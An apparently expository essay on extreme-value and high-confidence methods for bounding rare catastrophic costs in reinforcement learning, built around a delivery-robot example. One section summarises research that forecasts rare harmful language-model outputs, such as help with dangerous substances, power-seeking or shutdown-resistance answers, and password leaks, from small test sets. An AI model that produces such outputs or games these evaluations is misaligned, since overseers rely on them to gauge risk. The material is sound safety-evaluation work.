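Once the operator has estimates of σ and ξ, VaR and CVaR follow from two formulas. Let s be the share of deliveries that cost more than u, divided by the tail fraction τ. For τ smaller than that share and ξ below 1,

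VaR = u + σ × (s^ξ − 1)/ξ

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

When ξ is zero, (s^ξ − 1)/ξ becomes ln(s).

### One in 100,000 from 10,000 deliveries

Suppose 500 out of 10,000 deliveries cost more than u, and the operator estimates σ = 1 and ξ = 0.1. The operator wants the cost that only one delivery in 100,000 exceeds. The share above u is 5%, which is 5,000 times τ, so VaR is u + (5,000^0.1 − 1)/0.1, or about u + 13.4. CVaR is about u + 16.

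A record of 10,000 deliveries has only a 10% chance of containing a loss above the true VaR, so the estimate nearly always exceeds every loss in the record. Without a fitted tail, the operator would need about 300,000 deliveries to put a 95% upper limit on this VaR.

The estimate is also very sensitive to ξ. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. With 500 excesses and an estimated ξ of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.05, so two standard errors either way cover values from about 0 to 0.2. The table shows what each value of ξ implies when σ stays at 1.

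| ξ | VaR minus u | CVaR minus u |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 13.4 | 16.0 |
| 0.2 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| 0.5 | 139 | 281 |

The sampling error in ξ alone therefore allows a VaR from 8.5 to 22.5 above the threshold. Errors in σ and ξ partly offset each other, so a full calculation gives a somewhat narrower range. To narrow it to between 12.2 and 14.8, the operator would need about 12,100 excesses, which would take about 242,000 deliveries to collect. That is nearly as many as the 300,000 needed to set an upper limit without fitting a tail.

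### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold gives more excesses, which reduces the random error. But the theorem holds only in the limit of high thresholds, so the generalized Pareto distribution may fit badly at a lower one.

Costs that follow a standard normal distribution show how large this bias can be. Their ξ approaches 0 as u rises. Suppose the operator sets u at the top 5% and fits the excesses by the method of moments, which uses only their average and variance:

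ξ = ½ × (1 − average²/variance)

σ = average × (1 − ξ)

Even with unlimited data, this gives a ξ of −0.13. The fitted tail puts the one-in-a-billion cost at 4.9, but the correct value is 6.0. Costs above 4.9 actually occur in about 500 of every billion deliveries. The fitted tail also ends at 5.2, although normally distributed costs have no maximum. Setting u at the top 0.1% would reduce the bias, but 10,000 deliveries would then leave only ten excesses, and the standard error of ξ would be about 0.3.

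Analysts often choose the threshold u by looking at a plot. A training program has to choose it again after every update, so *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses an automatic procedure. It runs a goodness-of-fit test at each of 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile of the costs, and picks the lowest one above which the fits remain acceptable. If no threshold is acceptable, the program averages the worst observed costs instead.

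Passing the test is weak evidence, especially with few excesses. Zhou measured how toxic a language model's replies were, with and without random noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts and 100 excesses per condition, noise appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and every fit passed the test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. Zhou calculated that detecting a true difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 1,570 excesses per model, or about 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold is at the top 5%.

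The results also depend on the scale of measurement. Zhou's toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1. Across four models, the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean that scores have no maximum, even though they cannot exceed 1. The test rejected three of these four fits. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and raised the threshold to the top 1%, all four fits passed and the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0.

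### Training policies on a fitted tail

A program that learns from the CVaR of each batch makes no use of most episodes, and fitting a distribution to the tail lets it use more of them. At τ = 0.2%, only four episodes in a batch of 2,000 fall in the tail, but a fit with its threshold at the 79th percentile uses 420 excesses.

In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) build the fitted tail into the critic, the part of a learning program that predicts future reward for each situation and action. Their critic predicts a distribution of total future reward and replaces the worst 4% with a generalized Pareto distribution whose σ and ξ depend on the situation and action.

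They tested it on simulated robots that risked a large penalty whenever they entered a forbidden range. The table shows how often the robots were in that range, averaged over five trained agents.

| Robot | Three earlier methods | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running too fast) | 16.6% to 41.3% | 2.9% |
| Hopper (leaning too far) | 11.1% to 56.2% | 3.7% |
| Walker (leaning too far) | 14.8% to 20.2% | 3.0% |

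In exchange, the Walker agents earned the lowest reward of the four methods. The penalties were also not very rare. Each step in the forbidden range carried a 5% chance of a penalty, so an agent that stayed there for a 1,000-step episode would receive about 50.

The paper also offers a proof that the fitted tail reduces the variance of estimated extreme quantiles, but the proof compares n draws from the whole distribution with n draws from the tail alone. For the 99.9% quantile, the tail draws give a variance about 26 times lower, but it takes 25n ordinary draws to obtain n from the worst 4%. The advantage almost disappears when all of those draws are counted. Any real gain has to come from assuming the shape of the tail, and the proof does not measure that gain.

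Davar and colleagues instead use the fitted tail in a policy gradient method. After each batch, their program estimates CVaR from the generalized Pareto formula and adjusts the policy to lower it. They first tried it in an ideal case, where artificial costs followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, with ξ between 0.4 and 0.8. With 2,000 episodes per update, it approached the best policy faster than a program that averaged the four worst costs, and the advantage grew with ξ.

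Davar and colleagues also tested a more realistic problem, hedging. A financial institution has sold an option, a contract that pays the buyer if a stock rises above a set price, and it trades other assets to offset the possible payout. The policy had one adjustable number, the share of a particular risk to offset. They simulated a million price paths for each setting and estimated that the best share was about 0.60, which gave a CVaR of 40.4 at τ = 0.1%.

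The program with the fitted tail came closer to both numbers, whether it had 1,000 or 10,000 paths per update. Its advantage was larger with 1,000, where the worst 0.1% is a single path. Neither program converged to the true best value, which Davar and colleagues attribute to the bias of both estimates in finite samples.

Their program changes each policy parameter slightly and reruns the batch to see the effect, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, by Pérez Mendoza and Godin, instead holds the chosen threshold fixed and calculates the effect of all the parameters at once by automatic differentiation, as is usual in training neural networks.

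Its main test was another hedging problem, in which the stock occasionally jumped sharply upwards. Two identical networks learned to minimize CVaR at τ = 0.1%, one estimating it from the worst observed losses and the other from the fitted tail. The comparison used 100,000 ordinary price paths and a separate set of 3,000 extreme ones, on which the option's payout was in its highest 0.1%.

| Hedging loss | Worst observed losses | Fitted tail |
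|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On the extreme paths, the fitted tail reduced the average loss by 43%. But only one in 1,000 ordinary paths is this extreme, so this lowers the average loss over all paths by less than 0.01. According to the paper, the 43% reduction should not be read as an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison of four training runs per method, the fitted tail lowered CVaR faster at first, but the two methods reached similar values by about the 20th of 50 rounds.

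The advantage on extreme paths appeared with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths, and training on more paths did not clearly improve either network. The worst 0.1% of 400,000 paths is already 400 paths, so a shortage of tail data probably does not fully explain the advantage.

This program also falls back on the worst observed losses when no threshold passes the test. This avoids extrapolating from a bad fit, but the estimate then relies on the few observations that the fitted tail was meant to supplement. Even when a fit passes, the program restricts ξ to between 0 and 0.5, so it cannot represent a heavier tail.

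### Forecasting a language model's worst query

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries before it answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, uses extreme value theory to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

They rely on the fact that a model usually picks its words partly at random. The same query may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The chance that a query produces a given behaviour is its elicitation probability, which can be 0.1% for a query that looks harmless after a single try. The forecast has four steps:

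1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, treat the highest as a one-in-1,000 score, the second highest as a two-in-1,000 score, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of its rarity.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

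Suppose the line passes through an elicitation probability of 0.1% for one query in 100 and 1% for one query in 1,000. Between these points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The line is straight, so −ln p falls by a third of its current value each time the queries become ten times rarer. The forecast is 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

A straight line corresponds to ξ = 0 on the scale of the scores, so this method assumes the shape of the tail instead of estimating it. Jones and colleagues motivate the assumption partly by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls regularly as training grows. They treat searching through more queries as similar to training for longer.

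Jones and colleagues mainly tested requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries about each, written by a language model. In most tests, the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, because a program can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence without generating any answers. They made forecasts from small sets of queries and compared these with results from much larger sets.

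Among misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, which covered four models, tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000.

They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

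| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

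The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when every query has a low elicitation probability. If the model answers 10,000 queries once each, and each query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%.

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 or 500 complete answers per query and searched them for a keyword. About three-quarters of their forecasts were correct about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Another test used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, and varied the instructions to the model. The forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. For questions on which the model had favoured the safe answer throughout the evaluation, the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline.

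These tests extended the forecast at most a thousandfold, while forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend it a millionfold. The small and large sets came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if real users send different kinds of queries or if attackers change their approach after seeing how the model responds.

### Later tests on other queries

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on a set of 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each). It used 30% of the queries to predict the chance that at least one of the rest would have an elicitation probability above a given level. This is an easier test, since the remaining set was only a little more than twice as large as the set used to make the forecast. The paper measures elicitation probabilities by importance sampling, which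 could reduce the computation the forecasts need. Parulekar and Liu suggest that their splitting estimates could also serve as inputs to such forecasts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, obtained much worse results on real prompts. They took prompts with a toxicity label from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast made from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

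They trace the forecast error to three causes:

- **Random scatter in the highest scores.** With ten scores, this tends to make the line too steep and the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.
- **A tail that curves instead of following a straight line.** The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter.
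- **A rare kind of query that is missing from the test.** The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

A better forecasting method could correct for some scatter and curvature. But if a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common queries can predict the rare scores accurately.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger deployment set, and adjust the model so that its scores on the test set predict its highest scores on the deployment set. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where a language model must not reveal a password, and 14-fold in a small grid world with rare traps. If a kind of input is missing from the large set too, it produces no forecast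 error for the training to correct.

### A smooth tail of bumps and a separate cause of injury

Just as a kind of query can be missing, a kind of accident can be missing from the robot's damage bills. Suppose 5% of deliveries end in a bump that costs more than u, and the excesses over u follow an exponential distribution with σ = 1 and ξ = 0. Suppose also that a brake fault causes an injury in one delivery out of 50,000, at a cost of around u + 1,000.

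A record of 10,000 deliveries has an 82% chance of containing no injuries. It will contain about 500 bumps above the threshold u, and a generalized Pareto distribution will fit them very well because it is the correct distribution for bumps.

| At τ = one in 100,000 | CVaR minus u |
|---|---|
| Estimate from the bumps | 9.5 |
| Estimate if ξ is two standard errors higher | 15 |
| True value | about 1,000 |

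The estimate is about 100 times too low, a gap far larger than the sampling error. Data from more bumps would only narrow the range around 9.5. How hard the robot scrapes a wall doesn't depend on whether its brakes can fail, so bump sizes carry no information about how often the brakes fail or how large a loss an injury causes.

The theorem still holds in this example, but only at thresholds above about u + 8, where bumps are rarer than injuries. Excesses over such a threshold would describe the cost of injuries. A record of 10,000 deliveries usually contains no costs that high from either cause, so the operator cannot fit a tail there and cannot tell from the record that the threshold u is too low.

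A single injury in the record would not correct the estimate. With 500 typical bumps and one injury, the method of moments raises ξ from 0 to just under 0.5, the highest value it can produce, and puts CVaR at about u + 415. The fitted curve describes neither the bumps, whose losses almost never exceed u + 10, nor the injuries, whose losses are all around u + 1,000.

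## How much performance does a high-confidence safety guarantee give up?

An estimate from a fitted tail may be far too low. For a high-confidence guarantee, an operator accepts a policy only if an upper confidence limit on its cost is below the constraint. This limit is the observed average plus a margin for uncertainty, so the average must be below the constraint by more than the margin. This requirement excludes some safe policies, which may be the ones that perform best.

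Dividing the robot's costs by 100 puts the cost of every delivery between 0 and 1. For costs in this range, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). With n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.039, so if the average cost must not exceed 0.05, a policy passes only if its observed average is at most 0.011. We also assume that the average cost grows with the square of the robot's speed and reaches 0.05 at 2 metres per second. The table gives the speed at which the average cost plus the margin equals 0.05.

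| Test deliveries | Margin | Highest average that passes | Speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.011 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 1.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.046 | 1.92 |

Even at these speeds, the robot would fail about half of its tests by chance, so an operator who wants it to pass reliably has to run it even slower.

Much of this loss comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for costs that vary as widely as possible. If every cost is either 0 or 1, the robot can have at most 11 violations in 1,000 deliveries and still pass under Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 38 under the Clopper-Pearson calculation. The higher limit permits a speed of about 1.74 metres per second with a tenth of the data.

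The gap widens as the limit gets stricter. Hoeffding's inequality cannot certify a limit of 0.01 with fewer than about 15,000 deliveries, even if all of them have zero cost, because the margin alone is larger than 0.01. The rule of three needs only about 300 deliveries, all with zero cost. It works for any cost between 0 and 1, since the average cost cannot exceed the share of deliveries with a nonzero cost.

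A better inequality shrinks the margin but does not remove it. GS and colleagues could not certify a simulated car that was probably within its limit.

### Testing a new policy on old deliveries

An operator may want a guarantee before the new policy has made any deliveries. High-confidence off-policy evaluation calculates one from the old policy's log, using importance weights. The streets are the same under both policies, so the weight of a logged delivery is the probability that the new policy would have taken the same actions, divided by the probability that the old policy took them.

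Suppose the old and new policies differ only in how often they take a side street instead of the main road. The old policy takes it in 10% of deliveries and the new one in 50%. A logged delivery on the side street then counts as 0.5/0.1 = 5 deliveries, and one on the main road as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The average of the weighted costs is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected cost, but a single weighted cost can now be as high as 5, which makes Hoeffding's margin five times as wide. After 1,000 deliveries the margin is 0.19, so the bound could not certify a limit of 0.05 even if every recorded cost were zero.

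When the policies differ at every step, the weights multiply and their range becomes very large. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested this on a simulated car that must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Rewards were between 0 and 1, and episodes had at most 20 steps. The weighted reward of an episode could still exceed a billion, although the largest in 100,000 episodes was about 316. The goal was a lower limit on average reward, which corresponds to an upper limit on cost. The weighted average was 0.191.

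| Method | 95% lower limit on average reward |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the observed variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

The method caps the weighted rewards, replacing every value above the cap with the cap itself. This cannot raise the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also valid for the real one. Raising the cap discards less reward but widens the margin. The program uses a twentieth of the episodes to choose the cap (about 100 here) and calculates the limit from the rest.

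Capping weighted costs would be unsafe because it would understate the largest ones. An operator can instead score each delivery as 1 minus its cost and find a lower limit on the average score, but this works badly when costs are rare. Even if every delivery has zero cost, the weighted average score varies around 1 because the share of side-street deliveries differs between logs. In the street example, certifying an average cost of at most 0.01 this way would take roughly 48,000 clean deliveries. Applying the rule of three would take only 1,500. No weight exceeds 5, so the new policy's violation probability is at most five times the old one's, and certifying it takes five times as many clean deliveries as certifying the old policy. For the hill-climbing car, that factor would be more than a billion.

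Thomas and colleagues also simulated the choice of advertisements on a large company's website, using real data to build the simulator. The old policy got 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, or 12% more. Showing with 95% confidence that the new policy was better took data from 2 million visitors under the old one. A company that waited for this much data would have given up about 19,000 clicks. If clicks are roughly independent, trying the new policy on about 2,600 visitors would have given an even chance of showing the same thing. Most of the 2 million visitors were therefore needed because the new policy was evaluated without being tried.

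### Returning no solution

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds the test into a training algorithm. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged episodes to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the lower limit on the candidate's reward is below the required level, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the operator keeps the old policy. The algorithm also predicts whether each candidate would pass before choosing one, so it selects a modest improvement over a larger one that it predicts would fail.

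They compared three ways of calculating the limit. The capped method's error probability is at most δ in any fixed environment. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted rewards is normally distributed. The bootstrap resamples the logged episodes with replacement 2,000 times and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the resulting averages.

On the hill-climbing task, the exact method never changed the policy with 50 episodes but produced improvements with 900. Limiting how far candidates could move from the old policy, which reduces overfitting, lowered that number to 400. The bootstrap could give an approximate guarantee of improvement with as few as 50 episodes. With 5,000, all three methods found an optimal policy, so on this task the exact guarantee delayed improvement but did not reduce final performance.

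Wrong acceptances were much rarer than the permitted 5%. There were none on two of the three tasks and fewer than 0.6% on the hill-climbing task, whichever method the program used. This extra caution also reduced performance, because a less cautious test would have accepted good policies sooner.

Deploying improvements in steps recovers some of the lost performance, because each accepted policy collects data about behaviour closer to the best. With 200 episodes and either approximate method, a program that updated its policy as it went averaged 0.70 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single update after 200 episodes. But the stepwise version reuses old test data, which can influence later candidates, so even with the exact limit its guarantee holds strictly only until the policy first changes. The 5% also applies to each update separately, not to the whole sequence.

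### A separate definition of harm

A policy that earns more reward can still do more harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), therefore let the user define harm separately. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user supplies a measure g that is positive when a policy's behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

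P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the random draw of the training data. The algorithm can always meet this requirement by returning no solution.

The reinforcement learning example adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. Each episode was one day, and the constraint function g measured whether a new dosing policy made low blood sugar more common than under the old one. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made it more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. By the rule of three, 200 trials without an error give a 95% upper confidence limit of 1.5% on its error rate.

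Thomas and colleagues also trained programs to predict students' grades under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian programs needed a reasonable amount of data before they returned a solution, and then lost little accuracy. Two existing fairness methods always returned a solution, but each violated at least one of the definitions.

Low blood sugar is common enough to measure in a few months. The delivery operator could define g in the same way, as an increase in the probability of an injury. At one injury in 2,000 deliveries, however, a few months of daily episodes would probably include no injuries. The program would then have to return no solution for almost any change to the policy. The framework also does not address harms the user never considered.

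### Tighter intervals from a learned model

The logged episodes can also train a model of the environment, in which a program then simulates the new policy. This avoids importance weights and gives narrower intervals, but if the model has the wrong form, no amount of data will correct it. A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches:

estimate = model's prediction + weighted average of the model's errors on real episodes

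If the model predicts an average cost of 2.0 and the weighted errors average 0.3, the estimate is 2.3. The weights now multiply only the errors, which are small when the model is accurate.

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) applied the bootstrap to both kinds of estimate in *Bootstrapping with Models*. On the hill-climbing task and one where an agent must avoid falling off cliffs, both bootstrapped estimates gave tighter limits from less data than importance sampling alone. Their error rates were generally near or below the permitted 5%, but every method could exceed 5% with only two episodes.

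In the cliff task, a model of the wrong form produced a limit that was too cautious. Hanna and colleagues warn that a model can just as easily produce a limit that is too optimistic, which would make the method unsafe. In the hill-climbing task, the model kept the car where it was whenever the log had no data on an action, so the estimates were pessimistic. A more optimistic assumption would have raised the limit without any evidence.

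With little data, Hanna and colleagues' doubly robust estimate is also biased towards the old policy's value. This does no harm in a test of whether the new policy beats the old one, but if the old policy is safe, it can make an unsafe new policy appear to meet an absolute limit. They recommend exact methods when safety must be strictly guaranteed and enough data is available.

Some logs cannot support importance sampling. If the old policy always takes the main road, the log contains nothing about the side street. If a doctor made the decisions, nobody may know how likely each one was. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) also points out that in long episodes the weights vary so much that intervals based on them become useless. Its method compares how often the two policies visit each situation, which avoids multiplying weights over the whole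 episode, and then takes the worst case over a range of possible environments. That range can also include streets that have changed since the log was made, but widening it lowers the guaranteed reward.

### Intervals that use synthetic data

Adding many artificial episodes from a generative model to a log makes a confidence interval much narrower, but Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *PERRY* that it can also make the interval miss the true value. The table shows the widths of 95% intervals for a policy's average reward in three simulated tasks and one set of hospital records.

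| Task | Real data only | Synthetic data added without correction | Synthetic data with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing stock | 1,930 | 55 (missed the true value) | 1,918 |
| Treating sepsis | 1.58 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |
| Running robot | 282 | 152 (missed) | 282 |
| Giving potassium to patients | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |

The uncorrected intervals were narrow because they were calculated as if the artificial episodes were real data. In the stock task, the generative model's estimate of the policy's average reward was about −101, while the true value was about −429.

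Like a doubly robust estimate, the correction averages the synthetic episodes and then adds the weighted difference between real and synthetic ones. The weighted real episodes therefore still determine most of the interval's width. Only the sepsis interval became clearly narrower, by about a quarter. For the running robot and the hospital patients, a bootstrap on the real data alone gave slightly narrower intervals than the corrected method. Mandyam and colleagues suggest using whichever interval is narrower, but choosing after seeing both can raise the error rate, and they leave a rigorous rule to future work.

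In repeated tests, the corrected intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time, but each task was repeated only 25 or 50 times. The guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. It also requires knowing how likely the old policy was to choose each action. In the stock task, the old policy chose each of 11 actions with equal probability, about 9%. When the assumed probabilities were off by two percentage points for ten of the actions, the intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time.

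### Keeping the old policy until the evidence is clear

An operator with a tolerable policy already in use can keep it as a fallback. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) does this for systems such as search engines, which choose a ranking and observe the clicks. The method learns a new policy in the background and deploys it only when the lower confidence limit on its reward is at least as high as the upper confidence limit for the policy in use. They report that this earned more reward during training than either learning only from the old policy's log or exploring from the start.

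If each interval has a margin of 0.039, the new policy's estimated performance has to be about 0.08 better for the two intervals not to overlap. Jagerman and colleagues prove that the chance of deploying a worse policy at any one time is at most 2δ, or 10% at their setting of δ = 5%. The program checks after every round, so the chance of deploying a worse policy at least once over a long run could be higher.

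The fallback can also be partial. If the robot's log contains 5,000 crossings on dry streets and 12 on ice, the operator can let training change the robot's speed on dry streets and have the robot copy the old policy on ice. This gives up only the improvements on ice. But the guarantee is relative to the old policy, and 12 crossings are too few to tell whether the old speed on ice was safe.

### From averages to tails

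Most of these methods guarantee an average, as *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) notes before extending the approach to variance. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, also from 2021, Chandak and colleagues estimate the new policy's whole distribution of outcomes. For costs, the method works as follows:

1. Choose several cost levels. For each level x, add up the weights of the logged episodes that cost at most x, and divide by n. This estimates the share of the new policy's episodes that would cost at most x.
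2. Put a confidence interval around each share, dividing δ among the levels.
3. Join the intervals into a band. The true share can only rise as x rises, so the intervals also limit it between the chosen levels.
4. Find the distribution within the band that has the highest VaR or CVaR. That value is the upper limit.

This resembles Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper limit on CVaR, with weighted episodes and a margin that can vary with the cost. An upper limit on CVaR therefore still requires a known maximum cost B. The operator also needs to know how likely the old policy was to take each logged action, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

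For the earlier record of 10,000 deliveries without an injury, whose worst hundred all cost 10, the rule of three limited CVaR at τ = 1% to 12.7 when B was 100. Suppose the operator now uses the same record to judge the policy that takes the side street more often, whose weights go up to 5. Up to 15 in 10,000 of its deliveries could cost more than 10, instead of 3. These could fill 15% of the tail, which raises the limit on CVaR to

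0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 10 = 23.5

If the operator requires a CVaR of at most 20, the new policy fails. To pass, it would need about 13,500 clean deliveries from the old policy, or 2,700 of its own.

### When an approximate guarantee is good enough

The right amount of caution depends on how much harm a false acceptance does and how soon the operator would notice. A website that adopts a worse advertising policy loses some clicks, and a few thousand visitors may be enough to reveal the mistake. The site could easily lose more clicks by waiting for data from 2 million visitors before adopting a better policy.

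Waiting for proof can also cause injuries. If a regulator had required proof of a lower death rate before allowing Waymo's cars on the road, people would have driven those miles instead, and human drivers have far more injury crashes per mile by Waymo's benchmark.

Thomas and colleagues add that an exact method is exact only if the environment stays the same. If it changes, the error from assuming a normal distribution may be minor compared with the error caused by the change. Like Hanna and colleagues, they also point to the bootstrap's long record in medical research.

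That defence is weaker for rare violations, because the bootstrap can only resample events already in the data. If 1,000 test deliveries contain no violation, neither does any sample drawn from them, so the bootstrap and the t-test both give an upper limit of 0 on p. A robot with p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 deliveries without a violation, so a limit that should be wrong 5% of the time is wrong at least 37% of the time. At p = 0.0001, it is wrong at least 90% of the time. With no violations in 1,000 deliveries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003, which is above both values of p.

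## Why does a catastrophe absent from the data defeat estimates made from that data?

Even a valid upper limit on p may not show whether a robot can cause a catastrophe at all. After a million deliveries without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about three in a million on the probability of one per delivery. That limit is consistent with a robot that can never cause a catastrophe and with one that causes a catastrophe in every ten million deliveries.

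### Two worlds with the same test record

Suppose the operator does not know which of two robots it has. The catastrophe is impossible with the safe robot and has a probability of one in ten million per delivery with the dangerous one, which is otherwise identical. The operator runs a million test deliveries and, if they go well, makes a billion more.

| | Safe world | Dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
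| Chance that a million tests contain no catastrophe | 100% | 90.5% |
| Average number of catastrophes in a billion deliveries | 0 | 100 |

A clean record looks the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only the record must treat it the same way in both. This is true of a bootstrap, a fitted tail and a neural network.

A method could raise an alarm after some tests with no catastrophe, but it would then raise false alarms in the safe world too. If the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of tests in the safe world, the best possible method detects the dangerous world about 14% of the time, because it raises an alarm in the 9.5% of tests there that contain a catastrophe and in 5% of the others. An operator who first thought the two worlds equally likely should still give the dangerous one a 47.5% chance after a test with no catastrophe.

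A longer test can rule out smaller probabilities of catastrophe, but those it leaves open may still be dangerous. About 30 million clean deliveries would exclude a probability of one in ten million with 95% confidence, but not one in 100 million, which would still mean an average of ten catastrophes in a billion deliveries. In general, after n clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the average number of catastrophes in m deployed episodes is about 3m/n. The operator would need a test three times as long as the deployment to bring that limit down to one.

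### What an unseen cost adds to CVaR

Suppose an unseen catastrophe has probability q and cost L. If q is smaller than τ, catastrophes make up a share q/τ of the worst episodes. When L is much larger than VaR, they add about

qL/τ

to the true CVaR. An estimate from a clean test leaves this out completely. If the worst 1% of deliveries are otherwise all hard bumps costing 10, the estimated CVaR at τ = 1% is 10. A one-in-ten-million catastrophe that costs a million, as much as 10,000 injuries, raises the true value to 20.

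One definition of CVaR, based on reweighting, shows why its emphasis on the worst outcomes does not help when the sample contains no catastrophe. Deng and colleagues state this definition for rewards. For costs, CVaR is the highest average that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes without multiplying any of them by more than 1/τ. At τ = 1%, the adversary can make a catastrophe up to 100 times as common as it really is. But a catastrophe absent from the sample has an estimated probability of 0, which remains 0 when multiplied by 100.

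If a million deliveries pass without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts its probability q below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence, but it doesn't limit the size of the loss L. The catastrophe could still add up to 0.0003 × L to CVaR, the average loss over the worst 1% of deliveries. The data therefore can't put an upper limit on expected harm unless L has a known limit, as Bahadur and Savage's argument implies.

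### The total probability of everything not yet seen

An operator who cannot name the catastrophe in advance may instead want to know the total probability of all the outcomes that have not yet appeared in the data, which statisticians call the missing mass.

The rule of three does not apply to the total probability of all unseen events. Suppose every delivery follows one of 10,000 equally likely routes. After 10,000 deliveries, about 37% of the routes are still unseen, so the next delivery has about a 37% chance of following one of them. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03%. That limit is valid for an event chosen before the deliveries, but here the deliveries determine which routes count as unseen.

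The Good-Turing estimator approximates the missing mass by the share of the sample made up of outcomes that occurred exactly once. In the example, about 3,680 routes appear once in 10,000 deliveries, which gives the correct 37%. This works because, if one delivery is removed from the record, its route is new to the remaining record exactly when it occurred once in the full one. Repeating this check for every delivery measures how often a delivery brings a new route.

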